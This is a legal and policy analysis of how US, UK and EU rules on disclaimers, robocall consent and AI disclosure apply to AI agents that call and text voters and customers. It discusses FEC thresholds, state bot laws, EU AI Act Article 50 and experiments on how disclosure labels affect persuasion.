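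Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said the exemption could weaken a major deterrent to deceptive calls. The Wohl and Burkman case supports him, because under the proposed exemption the FCC could not have fined the two men for calling without consent. Other laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would remain, but prosecutors may have to prove what a caller intended or what effect the message had, which is much harder than proving a consent violation.

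Both sides overstate their constitutional case. In Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants (2020), political consultants challenged the ban on automated calls to mobile phones because Congress had exempted calls to collect government debts. The Supreme Court agreed that the exemption unlawfully favoured one kind of speech, but struck down only the exemption and kept the ban. Club for Growth can point out that the FCC's exemptions for parcel-delivery and bank calls also favour particular subjects. But so would an exemption for political calls, and a charity or a pollster asking about a nonpolitical subject could object to it on that ground.

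The exemption sought in the petition would remove only the consent requirement. Calls using an AI voice would still have to name the responsible party at the start and give a telephone number, so recipients could still identify an honest campaign. The exemption would matter more for callers who leave their names out, because recipients could no longer sue them for calling without consent unless the callers also broke the exemption's conditions.

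The FCC could have ruled as early as late October, but EPIC reported on 30 October, four days before the midterms, that it had not yet done so. The FCC appears not to have ruled before the election, which left the consent requirement in place.

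## Political disclaimers: who paid for a message and who authorised it

US election law requires many political messages to include a disclaimer, a statement of who paid for the message and whether a candidate authorised it. The telephone rules require callers who use a recorded or AI voice to say who initiated the call, but not who paid for it, and they don't cover most political texts. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) writes and enforces the disclaimer rules for federal elections. These rules are based on the assumption that anyone who contacts thousands of voters sends them all much the same message, which is no longer true of a campaign that uses an AI agent.

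### Who must include a disclaimer, and in what words

According to govinfo's *Title 52—Voting and Elections*, the federal disclaimer statute (52 U.S.C. 30120) applies when a political committee "makes a disbursement" to finance public political advertising. Political committees include candidates' own committees, party committees and political action committees (PACs), which raise money to spend on elections. The statute also applies to anyone else who pays for messages that expressly advocate a federal candidate's election or defeat, or who asks the public for contributions.

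The FEC's regulation, 11 CFR 110.11, gives the details. eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers* reproduces it:

| Who is paying | Messages that need a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| A political committee | All its public communications, whatever their content; more than 500 substantially similar emails; its public websites and apps |
| Anyone else | Public communications that expressly advocate a candidate's election or defeat, or ask for contributions |

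A separate category, electioneering communications, covers only television and radio.

Express advocacy includes phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat", and any wording that a reasonable person could interpret only as urging a candidate's election or defeat. An advocacy group that is not a political committee can therefore phone voters about a senator's record on hospitals, and ask them to complain to her, without a federal disclaimer. If the group uses an AI agent, a voter might ask it whether to vote against the senator, and the agent might say yes. The group would then have to know in how many other calls the agent had given a similar answer.

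The wording depends on who paid and who approved. Suppose a candidate named Rivera is running for the Senate and a group called Harbor PAC supports her:

| Situation | A disclaimer that would comply |
|---|---|
| Rivera's committee pays | "Paid for by Rivera for Senate" |
| Harbor PAC pays and Rivera's committee approves | "Paid for by Harbor PAC and authorized by Rivera for Senate" |
| Harbor PAC pays and acts alone | "Paid for by Harbor PAC, 555-0142, and not authorized by any candidate or candidate's committee" |

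A payer acting alone must give its full name and a street address, telephone number or website. Every disclaimer must be "clear and conspicuous", so a voice agent could not say it indistinctly at the end of a call. The disclaimer does not have to name the consultant who planned the message or the company whose software wrote it. This is sensible for AI agents, because the payer is usually the agent's principal.

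### The 500-message test

A telephone call counts as a public communication if it is part of a telephone bank, which the eCFR defines as more than 500 calls "of an identical or substantially similar nature" within any 30 days. Postal mail has the same threshold. The email rule also applies above 500 similar messages, but it has no 30-day limit and covers only political committees. Other groups' emails are internet communications, which the definition of public communication mostly excludes. An advocacy group could therefore email a million people the same message urging them to vote against a senator without including a federal disclaimer.

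Under the regulation, messages are substantially similar if they share "substantially the same template or language" and differ only in "non-material respects", such as the recipient's name, occupation or location. A campaign therefore can't avoid the duty by having software insert each voter's name and town into a script.

Steve Kramer's 9,581 identical calls in New Hampshire easily met the definition of a telephone bank. But Kramer could have argued that the disclaimer rule did not apply to them, because he was not a political committee and the recording discouraged voting in the primary without plainly asking anyone to elect or defeat a candidate.

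### A precedent from handwritten postcards

The closest precedent for individually composed messages is a 2018 complaint to the FEC about handwritten postcards. It alleged that cards supporting Democratic candidates, written by volunteers for a group called Postcards to Voters, lacked disclaimers. According to the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report*, volunteers asked a bot named Abby for voters' addresses and received talking points with them. The organisers wanted each card to include the candidate's name, party and office, the election date and one required sentence, and they encouraged volunteers to write the rest in their own words.

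The group stated that 6,376 volunteers sent 347,709 postcards for Doug Jones, who won a Senate seat in Alabama in 2017. The FEC's lawyers still recommended dismissing the complaint, because they did not think the evidence showed that more than 500 cards in any one election were substantially similar. Volunteers had chosen their own talking points, reworded them and designed their own cards, and no example showed one template reproduced over 500 times. The lawyers' report is advice to the commissioners, not a ruling, and it relied partly on gaps in the evidence that an investigation might have filled.

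An AI agent writes much as these volunteers did, but it is paid for differently. Each volunteer bought stamps and materials, so the lawyers could not tell whose spending the postcards represented, whereas a campaign that runs an agent pays the whole bill. An agent's messages would also be easier to collect as evidence, because its operator may have them all on file, while the postcards went to hundreds of thousands of homes.

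### Ten thousand messages from one agent

Suppose Rivera's committee has an AI agent phone 10,000 voters in October. Whether the calls need a disclaimer depends on how the agent composes them:

| How the agent composes each call | Are the calls substantially similar? |
|---|---|
| It reads a script and changes only the voter's name and town | Yes |
| It keeps the script's sentences but swaps words and changes their order | Probably |
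| It gets three talking points and words every call afresh | Unclear, though the postcard report suggests not |
| It picks a subject for each voter and responds to what the voter says | Probably not, unless more than 500 calls turn out much alike |

The threshold applies to the number of similar calls, not the total. To keep all 10,000 calls from being part of a telephone bank, the agent would need at least 20 materially different scripts, each used for no more than 500 voters. A script about farm subsidies would clearly differ from one about abortion, but a script for nurses would not differ from an otherwise identical one for teachers, because the regulation lists occupation as an example of a trivial difference.

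A real agent's calls would not divide neatly into 20 groups, and the regulation gives no method for measuring similarity. One call may closely resemble a second, and the second a third, although the first and third have little in common. An investigator could therefore count more or fewer than 500 similar calls, depending on which call the others were compared with.

The FEC could argue that the campaign's instructions to the agent are the "template", since all 10,000 calls come from them. That reading would fit the rule's purpose of telling voters who is paying. But a template is normally text that appears in the finished message, and the volunteers' shared talking points, which worked much like an agent's instructions, did not satisfy the FEC's lawyers. Under the current wording, the campaign probably has the better argument. The FEC could solve the problem by counting every message that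 one payer's system sends, whatever its wording, but it would have to amend its regulations.

The FEC could also rely on a catch-all in the definition of public communication, which includes "any other form of general public political advertising". Ten thousand calls to strangers seem to fit that description, but if calling many strangers were enough, the 500-call threshold would have little purpose.

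Losing the disclaimer matters less for AI-voiced calls than for written messages, because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's naming rule applies even to a single call. A campaign that registers to text through Campaign Verify has identified itself to the carriers, but voters don't see that record. An honest campaign can avoid the question by putting "Paid for by Rivera for Senate" in every message.

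### Text messages and the bumper-sticker exception

Texts are harder to classify than calls because the definition of a telephone bank mentions only calls. The FEC's definition of get-out-the-vote activity lists SMS among the ways of reaching voters by telephone, but it applies to a different set of rules. In 2021 two Democratic campaign organisations, the DSCC and the DCCC, asked the FEC whether texts to their supporters were public communications. The FEC had not answered when its lawyers wrote the postcard report.

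Bumper stickers, pins, pens and similar small items don't need a disclaimer if it "cannot be conveniently printed" on them. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2002-09* (2002) extended this exception to certain text messages. Target Wireless, which sent news and sports scores to mobile phone subscribers, wanted to add short political advertisements. Messages were limited to 160 characters, and the two parts of a longer one were unlikely to arrive together. The company pointed out that a disclaimer for a union's PAC could take up 98 characters, leaving 62 for the score and the advertisement. The commission approved the exception by four votes to one, according to the FEC's *Corrected Certification* (2002).

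Campaigns should be careful about relying on that opinion. The commission warned that its conclusion would not apply if the material facts changed, and they have. Modern phones join the parts of a long text, so a disclaimer no longer has to take space from the message. Target's subscribers had also ordered the news that came with the advertisements, whereas many voters never asked for a campaign's texts.

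A later case does not exempt texts from the disclaimer rules. In August 2018 someone complained that David Richardson's congressional campaign had sent a text without a disclaimer. The commissioners voted 6–0 in June 2021 to find no reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law, according to the FEC's *MUR #7478*. The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* notes that the campaign denied creating the text, so the dispute concerned who had sent it as well as what it should have contained.

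Without a disclaimer, investigators have to rely on other records to identify the sender. In another case, the FEC's *Statement of Reasons in MUR 6543* lists as "unknown" the respondents behind an anonymous phone message attacking a politician named McHenry. The commission's lawyers recommended finding reason to believe that the respondents had violated the law, partly because the call allegedly lacked a proper disclaimer. Even after such a finding, investigators would still need telephone records to learn who was responsible.

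The American Association of Political Consultants argues that long disclaimers make short texts impractical, and asks lawmakers to allow them on a linked web page instead (AAPC, 2025). It also wants an exemption for opinion research. The FEC already allows a compromise for paid internet advertisements. If a full disclaimer would fill more than 25 percent of the space, the advertiser may name the payer in the advertisement and put the rest one click away. Target's 98-character disclaimer would have filled 61 percent of a text, well above that threshold.

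The FEC's compromise would work better for texts than the consultants' proposal. Banks and regulators tell people not to tap links in unexpected texts, so recipients who follow that advice would never see a disclaimer that appears only on a linked web page.

### Paid advertisements and free posts

An internet message needs a disclaimer if it is "placed or promoted for a fee" on someone else's website, device, app or advertising platform. Whoever pays for the placement is responsible for the disclaimer, even if another person or an AI system created the content.

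An ordinary social media post does not need a federal disclaimer because it costs nothing to publish. If Harbor PAC pays a platform $50 to promote one post, the post must name Harbor PAC. If it instead pays a software company $50,000 for agents that write thousands of free posts and replies, the posts probably don't have to name anyone, because the PAC is paying for the writing and not the placement. This gap existed before AI, since a PAC could always hire people to post, but hiring enough of them to answer thousands of strangers individually used to be expensive.

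### Payers with uninformative names

A disclaimer names the payer but not the payer's donors, so a voter who reads "Paid for by Neighbors for a Brighter Valley" learns little from the name. If the group is a political committee, the voter can look up its larger donors in reports to the FEC. Other groups can often keep their donors secret. Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a statement by a political reform organisation, says that wealthy interests spend millions through such "dark money" groups. The organisation wants Congress to make political advertisers disclose their donors before Election Day.

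An AI agent for a group like this could obey the disclaimer rule in every message and voters still might not know whose money paid for the messages. Knowing the payer still helps a regulator or a court, because they then have an organisation they can question, fine or sue.

### Two state rules

Some states have applied their disclaimer laws to texts and automated calls. In 2018, after complaints about political texts, Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, Jeff Mangan, announced that he would enforce the state's attribution law against them. The law required election communications to disclose who funded them and include contact details, according to the Powder River Examiner's *Commissioner of Political Practices responds to concerns over political robotexts* (2018). His statement did not mention a minimum number of similar messages for the law to apply. If there is no minimum, a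 campaign could not avoid the law by having an AI agent write each text differently.

California's Fair Political Practices Commission took a similar approach when it advised a company planning a political texting service. It said committees had to put "paid for by" disclaimers on communications including robocalls and electronic media advertisements.

State rules don't fill every gap in the federal one. The FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers*, a guide for campaigns, advises that a message solely about federal candidates need not comply with state disclaimer laws. Mangan had received complaints about federal, state and local campaign texts, and promised to enforce the law on all of them. A federal campaign could have disputed his power over its texts. For an AI agent that supports a candidate for governor, the state's rule would matter more than the FEC's.

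### Britain and the European Union

The United Kingdom goes further than the United States on unpaid posts. The Elections Act 2022, whose digital rules took effect in November 2023, requires campaign material to carry an imprint with the name and address of the promoter, the person who causes it to be published. If the promoter acts for someone else, the imprint must identify that person too. Paid political advertisements need an imprint whoever publishes them. Unpaid material needs one if it seeks to influence voters and comes from a party, a candidate, an elected office-holder or a registered campaigner.

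The British approach suits AI agents better. A promoter is whoever causes publication, so a party can't argue that its software was the author. The Act also has no threshold based on similar wording, so a party whose agent wrote 10,000 different posts would have to put an imprint in each one or, if that wasn't practical, somewhere directly accessible from it. But the rule on unpaid material doesn't cover a private supporter whose AI assistant posts in favour of a candidate. It is less clear whether a private message to one voter counts as publication, which legally means making material available to the public or a section of it.

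The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 partly addresses the problem of uninformative sponsor names. Since 10 October 2025, a political advertisement must have a label that identifies its sponsor and, where relevant, whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. The label must lead to a notice with details such as how much the sponsor spent and where the money came from. The regulation covers advertising in any medium but excludes opinions that people express in a personal capacity. The company that publishes an advertisement is responsible for labelling it. It is uncertain how far this duty applies to a political party that uses its own AI agent to message voters instead of hiring a publisher.

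In response, Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025, complaining that the rules were too broad or unworkable. Parties can still post on these platforms for free. The regulation may therefore have pushed some campaigning out of labelled, searchable advertisements and into ordinary posts and direct messages, which AI agents can produce cheaply.

### Whether people notice disclaimers

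Most research on political disclaimers concerns television and social media advertisements. *Invisible transparency* (Binford, Wojdynski and colleagues, 2021) tracked people's eye movements as they looked at political advertisements on Facebook, and found that the disclosures attracted little attention. People may be more likely to read a disclaimer in a text message, which has less clutter than a Facebook page, but the study did not test this.

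A disclosure may help people who read it recognise an attempt to persuade them without making the message much less persuasive. In *Shielding citizens?*, Dobber and colleagues (2023) tested several proposed disclosure formats on 1,331 people. Two formats made participants more aware of the persuasion attempt but hardly reduced the advertisement's effect.

Information about donors seems to matter more. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Ridout, Franz and Fowler showed people attack advertisements from candidates and from unknown groups. The unknown groups' advertisements were more effective until the researchers told participants who had funded them. An unfamiliar name in a disclaimer may therefore help the sponsor, which strengthens the case for the EU's requirement to identify whoever controls the sponsor.

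These experiments measure only the effect on recipients. A disclaimer can also help a journalist or an opposing campaign with a copy of the message check who paid for it. AI agents make this harder if they send each voter different wording, because one copy no longer shows what the others contained.

### Whether the FEC could act in 2026

The FEC could not enforce any of these federal rules during the 2026 midterm elections. It has six seats and needs four commissioners to open an investigation, approve a penalty or change a regulation. It had lacked that number since 1 May 2025, according to NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026), and on election day it had two. It still published campaign finance reports and queried errors in them.

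The number of unresolved cases doubled within a year, from 154 to 307, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*. About a third were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

The FEC could not clarify how the 500-message test applies to AI agents, because advisory opinions and new regulations also need four votes. In July 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives asked the FEC for help with artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). The two remaining commissioners could not make rules in response.

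Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, expected the Senate to confirm two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission in a vote planned for the evening of 7 December 2026. They would bring the commission back to four members, so every decision would need a unanimous vote.

The law remained in force during the vacancies. If a campaign's agent sent texts without a required disclaimer in October 2026, the FEC could still seek a penalty until October 2031.

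## Rules that require a machine to say it is a machine

Several laws require an AI disclosure. This is separate from naming the responsible party, as election disclaimers and the telephone rules require.

Suppose Rivera's Senate campaign has an AI agent phone voters. If the agent opens with "Hi, I'm an AI, do you have a minute to talk about hospitals?", voters know that they are talking to a machine but not who sent it, and the opening doesn't satisfy the FCC's rule for artificial voices. "Hi, this is Rivera for Senate" does satisfy the rule because it names the campaign, though voters may think a volunteer is speaking.

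The main AI disclosure rules differ in what triggers them and in whether they also require a name:

| Rule | When a disclosure is due | Must it name the responsible party? |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | A bot is used online to deceive someone about a sale or a vote | No |
| California's rule on recorded calls | A recorded message uses an artificial voice | Yes |
| Utah's AI law | A consumer asks, or a licensed professional uses AI in a high-risk interaction | No |
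| Maine's chatbot law | A reasonable consumer could mistake the chatbot for a person | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | An AI system interacts directly with people, unless this is obvious | Not in the Act, but official guidelines ask it of agents |
| FCC proposal of 2024 | A caller uses an AI-generated voice | Existing rules already require this |

### State laws in the United States

California's bot law, in force since 2019, is narrower than its reputation suggests. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the person using it also intends to deceive them about the content of the message in order to promote a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

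A roofer's agent could therefore answer homeowners on a neighbourhood website as "Dave" and probably break no rule, as long as the prices it quoted were genuine, because it would be concealing only that it is a machine. A campaign's agent could likewise pose as a local voter if it made accurate statements about a candidate's record. Even when the content is false, a prosecutor has to prove what the person behind the bot intended.

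The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the law, but a committee held it back in August 2025. California has instead added rules for particular products. According to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), operators of companion chatbots must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled. In September 2026, the governor signed a separate law on customer service chatbots.

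In 2025, Maine adopted a similar test for commerce in general. A business may not use a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business clearly tells the consumer otherwise. The law doesn't require proof of intent, so "Dave" would probably violate it. Utah's law, passed in 2024 and narrowed in 2025, mostly requires disclosure only when the consumer asks. Licensed professionals such as doctors must disclose without being asked, but only in high-risk interactions. Both laws concern dealings with consumers, so they generally wouldn't cover a political campaign's agent.

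California requires much more for recorded phone calls. Under *Public Utilities Code section 2874*, a live person must introduce the call, give the organisation's name, address and telephone number, ask whether the recipient agrees to hear the recording, and say if the recording uses an artificial voice. Legislators had considered regulating artificial voices more broadly. Emilio Perez, a legislative analyst, warned that this might also cover lawful businesses, and recommended requiring disclosure instead.

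This rule fits AI agents badly. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it applies to equipment that can play a prerecorded message, but an agent that composes each sentence during the call has no recording to announce. If a court applied the rule to agents anyway, a person would have to introduce every call, which would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

More than half the states also regulate AI-made political advertisements, usually those that falsely show a candidate doing or saying something. Florida, for example, requires a notice on such material if the advertiser means to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. Legislators wrote these laws for fake pictures, video and audio. A text in which an agent argues for Rivera in its own words depicts nobody and would not normally need a label. The FCC's separate 2024 proposal on political advertising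 would not have covered such a text either, since it applied only to television and radio, according to Akin Gump.

### The European Union's rule for AI agents

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide interactive AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that many businesses expected to delay the duty, entered into force on 27 July, according to Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The law mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* explains. The only Article 50 deadline it extended was for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, which systems already on the market had to add by 2 December 2026.

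The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the duty to agents no matter who starts the conversation, so it covers an agent that phones or writes to strangers. A voice agent can say at the start that it is an AI, and an agent's email can carry a label at the top. It is not enough to call the agent an "assistant", put a notice in the terms and conditions, or play only a special tone. The agent must also disclose what it is when anyone asks. Providers may skip the disclosure only where there is "almost no doubt left" that the agent is an AI.

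Under the guidelines, agents must also disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting", so the recipient would know both that a machine is calling and whom it represents.

The legal basis for this second requirement is weak. Article 50 mentions only informing people that they are interacting with an AI system, and the guidelines' passage on what a notice should contain covers only that. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. A provider fined because its agent disclosed that it was an AI but did not name anyone would have a reasonable defence.

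The duty falls on the provider, which may supply the same agent to thousands of customers and cannot know in advance whom each copy will represent. The provider could build the agent to state the name on the customer's account, but Article 50 does not require anyone to check that name. A fraudster could therefore open an account in a bank's name and have the agent claim to represent that bank.

The Act exempts people from the duties of users when they act in a purely personal capacity, but it does not exempt the company that made the AI assistant they use. If a tourist asks her assistant to phone a restaurant in Lisbon and book a table, the assistant should therefore tell the restaurant that it is an AI and, under the guidelines, that it is calling for her.

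Steve Kramer's fake Biden calls would have fallen under the part of Article 50 that requires professional users of AI to label deepfakes, which include audio that imitates a real person and would falsely seem authentic. The duty for interactive systems would not have applied, because the calls played a recording and held no conversation. The part on deepfakes also covers AI-written text published to inform the public about politics and other matters of public interest. A party whose agent posts about hospital funding may need to label the posts, unless someone reviews their substance and the party takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that a spell-check does not count as review.

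National authorities enforce most of these rules and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

### The FCC's proposal and the bills in Congress

In August 2024, six months after ruling that AI voices count as artificial, the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose them. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) defined an AI-generated call as an outbound telephone call that uses computational technology or machine learning "to process natural language and produce voice or text content." The definition includes large language models and predictive algorithms as examples, but it might also cover older software that reads appointment reminders aloud.

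The FCC's proposal would have required callers using an AI-generated voice to say so at the beginning of each call. When asking people to consent to artificial or prerecorded voices, callers would also have had to say that this might include AI-generated calls. The FCC asked whether a special tone or icon could deliver the warning, and whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting other automated calls from the same company. It proposed exempting people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to talk on the phone.

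The limit to outbound calls leaves a gap. If a homeowner gets a text from the roofer's agent and calls the number in it, the agent that answers would not have to disclose anything. The FCC chose this limit because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts only making calls, and because the agency did not want to burden ordinary customer service lines.

The proposal would have done even less about texts. It covered AI-written texts only if an autodialer sent them, which excludes almost all software that texts people from a list. For the texts it covered, the sender would have had to make the new disclosure when asking for consent, not in the text itself.

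The FCC appears never to have adopted the proposal. The Congressional Research Service listed no such rule when it reviewed the agency's work on robocalls in May 2026. The FCC's later proposals have focused on verified caller names and checks on customers.

The QUIET Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require an AI disclosure in robocalls that imitate a human being and double the maximum penalties for using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud or cause harm. Another House bill, H.R. 334, would instead require AI-generated phone messages to identify whoever initiated the call and give a telephone number or address. This would add little to existing FCC rules, but it would make the requirement for AI messages more legally secure now that courts can disregard the FCC's interpretations. As of May 2026, Congress had held no hearings on robocalls since the session began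 in January 2025. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### Experiments on disclosure

The best-known evidence that disclosure matters is *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019), which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from a human worker or a chatbot. When the chatbot did not reveal that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation began, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. The drop was smaller when it disclosed later in the call. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic.

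The calls followed a tight structure, and few customers in 2019 had spoken to a machine that could hold a good conversation. The effect may well be larger or smaller now.

Labeling political messages as AI-written had almost no effect on their persuasiveness in an experiment by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. The researchers had 1,601 Americans read a message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, that supported one of four policies, such as paying college athletes or importing prescription drugs. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

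Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. It rose about 1 point less among participants who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label, and 0.1 points more than among those who saw no label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison with no label matters more for policy, because a disclosure law would normally leave human-written messages unlabelled. The confidence interval for that comparison ran from −1.73 to 1.96, so a label could have cancelled at most about a fifth of the message's effect.

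Of the people who saw the label, 94.6 percent believed it, so they had not simply ignored it. For older participants, the AI label did make the message less persuasive, by about 3 points compared with the human label. Few people have firm views on these policies, and the label described the AI as an expert, which may have made it sound more credible than "AI-generated" alone would.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when told that an AI had written them, particularly if the alternative was a human expert. In another, people preferred vaccine messages they thought came from human authorities. But disclosure made little difference when an AI had tailored the message to the reader's personality. That finding matters for AI agents because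 they can tailor every message they send.

The sales calls and the policy messages also tested different decisions. The bank's customers could hang up, while participants in the policy experiment had already agreed to read a message. Disclosure may therefore have much more effect on whether people give an agent their time than on what they think of its arguments. If so, requiring it would help people avoid unwanted conversations but do little to counter propaganda.

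### The dispute over requiring disclosure

Consumer groups want disclosure on only some AI-voiced calls. In *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers* (2024), written with three other groups, the National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that it makes no difference to a patient whether a recorded person or an AI reads out the time of an appointment. The center supported disclosure when the AI converses with the recipient, and when it imitates a particular person or falsely claims to represent a particular business or government body.

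The center's main example is debt collection. An AI collector may ask questions to find out how much a debtor can pay, then press for immediate payment. A debtor who thinks the collector is a person may reveal more, or give too much weight to a made-up statement about legal rights. Knowing that the collector is a machine would at least give the debtor a reason to check such statements.

The case for disclosure rules is weaker for cloned voices. The center describes a mother in Georgia who heard what sounded like her kidnapped daughter, and a man demanding $50,000. A criminal making that call will not announce that the voice is artificial. A disclosure rule would not have warned the mother, though it would give prosecutors one more violation to charge, and an easy one to prove.

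The arguments on the business side are mostly about cost and legal risk. The FCC itself raised several in its notice. Large companies have spent years collecting consent to automated calls, and might have to ask millions of customers again if the old consent did not mention AI. Callers that followed the current rules could be sued under new ones. Customers might also miss calls they want. The FCC also asked whether an AI disclosure would give people useful information when callers must already give their names.

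Exempting simple reminders, as the consumer groups suggest, would remove much of the burden. The FCC could deal with consent that people have already given by applying the new wording only to future agreements, an option it raised. Adding a sentence to the start of a call costs almost nothing.

The remaining cost is lost sales. If customers still react as they did in 2019, a company that discloses its agent will lose business to one that does not, which is an argument for making every company disclose. Customers may also underestimate the machine and turn down offers that would have suited them. But it is hard to defend a sale that depends on the customer not knowing who or what is selling.

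The exemption for simple calls is hard to apply when a call turns into a conversation. A pharmacy's agent may call with a one-sentence reminder, and the patient may then ask about side effects. By then it is too late for an opening disclosure. A workable rule would require the disclosure from any agent that is able to converse, even if the call ends after the reminder.

### When most messages are partly AI-written

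A disclosure is most informative when AI messages are unusual. In the policy experiment, 39 percent of people who saw no label assumed that a human had written the message, 31 percent assumed an AI had, and the rest were unsure. As more people assume that AI wrote what they are reading, they will learn less from a label that confirms it. The European Commission already worries about "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear everywhere.

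It is also becoming harder to tell which messages need a label. Suppose an employee of the pharmacy uses AI to draft replies to patients. Under the Commission's guidelines, the replies need no disclosure if a person has properly reviewed and sent them. The pharmacy is within this exception if she reads each draft and corrects a few, but probably not if she selects 200 drafts and clicks "send" without reading them, because having the chance to review them is not enough. The patients would receive the same words either way, so a regulator would need the pharmacy's records to tell the difference.

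Recipients may care less about who drafted a message than about whether a person has read it, whether a person will see the reply, and whether the sender will honour its promises. They can't learn any of this from the label "AI-generated". They could learn the first from "A pharmacist has checked this message" and the second from "replies go to an automated system". Naming the responsible party remains useful however common AI writing becomes, because a patient who gets wrong advice needs to know which pharmacy to complain to.

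### When the recipient's own agent reads first

More and more people let an AI assistant sort their email or answer their phone. If a pharmacy's AI agent sends a message about a prescription and labels it as coming from a machine, the patient's assistant may shorten it to "Your prescription is ready" and drop the label.

The EU guidelines exclude background exchanges between AI systems when the output is not meant to reach a person. This message is meant for the patient, so the pharmacy's agent would have to disclose that it is an AI. The patient's assistant must also identify itself to her as an AI, including when it relies on another system's output. But the guidelines do not clearly require it to pass on the pharmacy's label.

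An assistant could make better use of disclosures than most people do. Its owner could tell it to reject AI sales calls but accept AI reminders from her pharmacy, and it would keep reading the notices no matter how many arrived. Machine-readable marks would make this easier, although under the guidelines a hidden mark alone does not satisfy the duty to inform a person. But filtering also gives senders a stronger reason to hide their use of AI. If assistants reject every seller that admits to using AI, the sellers that get through will include those that lie about it.

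Sometimes no person reads the messages. A homeowner might tell her AI assistant to get a gutter repaired, and the assistant might settle the price with the roofer's agent. A rule that makes each agent disclose that it is artificial is of little use here. The homeowner still needs to know which roofer has agreed to do the work, and the roofer needs to know who has agreed to pay.

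## Who is legally the sender when an AI agent decides to send

If a roofer tells an AI agent to find ten jobs this week, it may phone 200 strangers in his name without his knowledge. To decide whether he is legally responsible for those calls, US courts would use tests that regulators developed for telemarketers, texting apps and calling platforms. In nearly all the cases behind those tests, a person chose whom to contact or what to say.

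### What it means to initiate a call

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) applies to whoever "makes" or "initiates" a call, but defines neither word. The FCC supplied a definition in a dispute involving Dish Network, a satellite television company whose independent retailers sold subscriptions by phone. Philip Charvat sued the company because of 30 calls, and it replied that independent contractors had made them.

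Under the FCC's *Declaratory Ruling* (2013), a person initiates a call by taking "the steps necessary to physically place" it. Several states wanted a wider definition that included any seller whose payments lead to the calls. The FCC thought this would cover companies with only a remote connection to a call, such as a manufacturer whose goods a shop sells by phone. But it accepted that a seller could be involved enough to count as the initiator, for example by giving "specific and comprehensive instructions" on a call's timing and manner.

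In 2025 a court applied this idea to Dyck O'Neal, which had used a platform called VoApps to leave voicemails about debts. The court held that Dyck O'Neal had initiated the calls even though VoApps sent them, according to TCPAWorld's *Not Minimal* (2025), a post on a blog by lawyers who defend companies in TCPA suits. Dyck O'Neal had supplied the list of numbers to call, the message, the delivery time and the caller ID numbers, whereas the roofer gave his agent none of these.

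### When sellers answer for their telemarketers

A seller that did not initiate a call may still be vicariously liable, or legally responsible for what someone else did. The FCC based this on the common law of agency, the judge-made rules about people who act for others. In the ordinary case, a telemarketer has agreed to act for the seller and under its control. A seller may also be liable if it gives outsiders good reason to believe that the telemarketer represents it, perhaps by letting the telemarketer use its trademark or enter orders in its sales system. Finally, a seller may ratify unlawful calls, and so become liable for them, by knowingly accepting their benefits.

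A contract that forbids illegal calls does not by itself protect the seller from liability, but the seller is not liable merely because it benefited from a call.

The FCC reasoned that sellers are in the best position to supervise their telemarketers. Many telemarketers have no money, hide their identity or work abroad, so a consumer who could sue only the telemarketer would often recover nothing.

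Ajit Pai, then an FCC commissioner, wanted a stricter rule for calls to people on the do-not-call registry. The Act lets them sue over calls "by or on behalf of" a company, and Pai thought this covered calls by telemarketers outside the seller's control. In return, the Act gives sellers a defence if they have reasonable procedures to prevent such calls. The majority said the FCC might be able to adopt a broader rule after public consultation. Pai's reading would suit AI agents, because a homeowner suing a roofer would not have to prove how much control the roofer had over software the roofer probably doesn't understand.

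Courts do not have to follow the FCC's guidance on agency law. Dish challenged two paragraphs of the guidance in *Dish Network, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*, and a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the challenge because the guidance did not bind courts, according to *DC Circuit Court Holds That FCC Guidance on Agency Law in TCPA*. But agency law comes from the courts, so they would probably hold many sellers liable even without the FCC's guidance.

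### When the platform is the caller

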